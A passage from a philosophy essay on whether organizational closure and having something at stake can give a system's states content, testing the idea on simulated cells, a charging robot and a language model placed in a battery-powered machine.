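The other reading is that closure is a pattern of dependence, which any material could realize. Schwitzgebel quotes Maturana and Varela's remark that a machine's organization doesn't specify the properties of its components. A commenter on his post describes, but doesn't accept, the opposing argument that no robot could do what a cell does, because a cell builds and maintains cells while a robot would build and maintain robots. But both would be maintaining *themselves*, much as a cow and a lion both feed themselves, though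 they eat different food.

The two readings conflict less often than they seem to. Someone who thinks any pattern of the right kind is enough should still deny that the simulated animal qualifies, because the pattern is missing even inside the simulation, where the animal's legs never wear out and it never rebuilds them. Schwitzgebel's robot has a real need for power, so someone who rejects simulated need has no reason to reject the robot just because it is made of plastic and metal.

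They do conflict over a detailed simulation of a cell, in which simulated enzymes break down and others replace them. The computer's circuits do all the physical work, and no simulated enzyme repairs a circuit. A defender could reply that a plant also depends on the sun without having to maintain it, but the comparison is only partly right, because the plant's own structures put the sun's energy to use.

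López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) warn in *A Matter of Time* that a diagram of closure doesn't by itself show how a particular system realizes it. They call for evidence about the system's material, its timing and the effects of intervening on it. Montévil and Mossio's constraints act on flows of energy and matter, so on their account the material can vary, but one physical thing has to depend on another. This requirement excludes the simulated cell but doesn't rule out the robot.

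### Adding a battery

According to the argument from stakes, a network's states have no content of their own because nothing is at stake for the network. Suppose we put a trained language model that outputs "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia in a machine with wheels and a battery. A separate controller drives the machine to a charger whenever the battery falls below 20 percent. The model's weights and answers stay the same.

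If having something at stake were enough to give every state in the system content, adding the controller would have turned the model's answer about Australia from a mere string of words into a false statement. And if a technician plugged the machine into the wall and removed the controller while the model was answering, the sentence would stop being about Australia halfway through. That is hard to believe, because the battery has nothing to do with the capital of Australia.

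A self-maintenance theorist could say that only the controller's states gain content. When the controller drives toward the charger, it presupposes that the charger is there, and it can be wrong. The model's states gain none, because they do nothing for the machine. This is more plausible, but the argument from stakes must then show that the state in question is connected to the stake in the right way, as well as that the system has something at stake. The theorist has to say what that connection is without denying content to most human beliefs, such as beliefs about the capital of Australia, which few people need in order to survive.

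A strict closure theorist can answer that the controller doesn't give even the machine a stake. Driving to a charger keeps the battery charged, but it doesn't make or repair any part of the machine, and an engineer supplied the controller. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise require a system to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is. On this view, the added module changes nothing. Someone who bases content on training history would agree about the model, because the module doesn't alter how the model got its weights.

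We could instead connect the model's answers to the battery. Suppose the machine has to buy its electricity, and customers pay only for answers they consider correct. A wrong answer about Australia now puts the machine at risk, as a bad book would have put sami at risk before the allowance. But if most customers believe that the capital is Sydney, answering "Sydney" keeps the machine running, so payment raises the same problem as training on human ratings.
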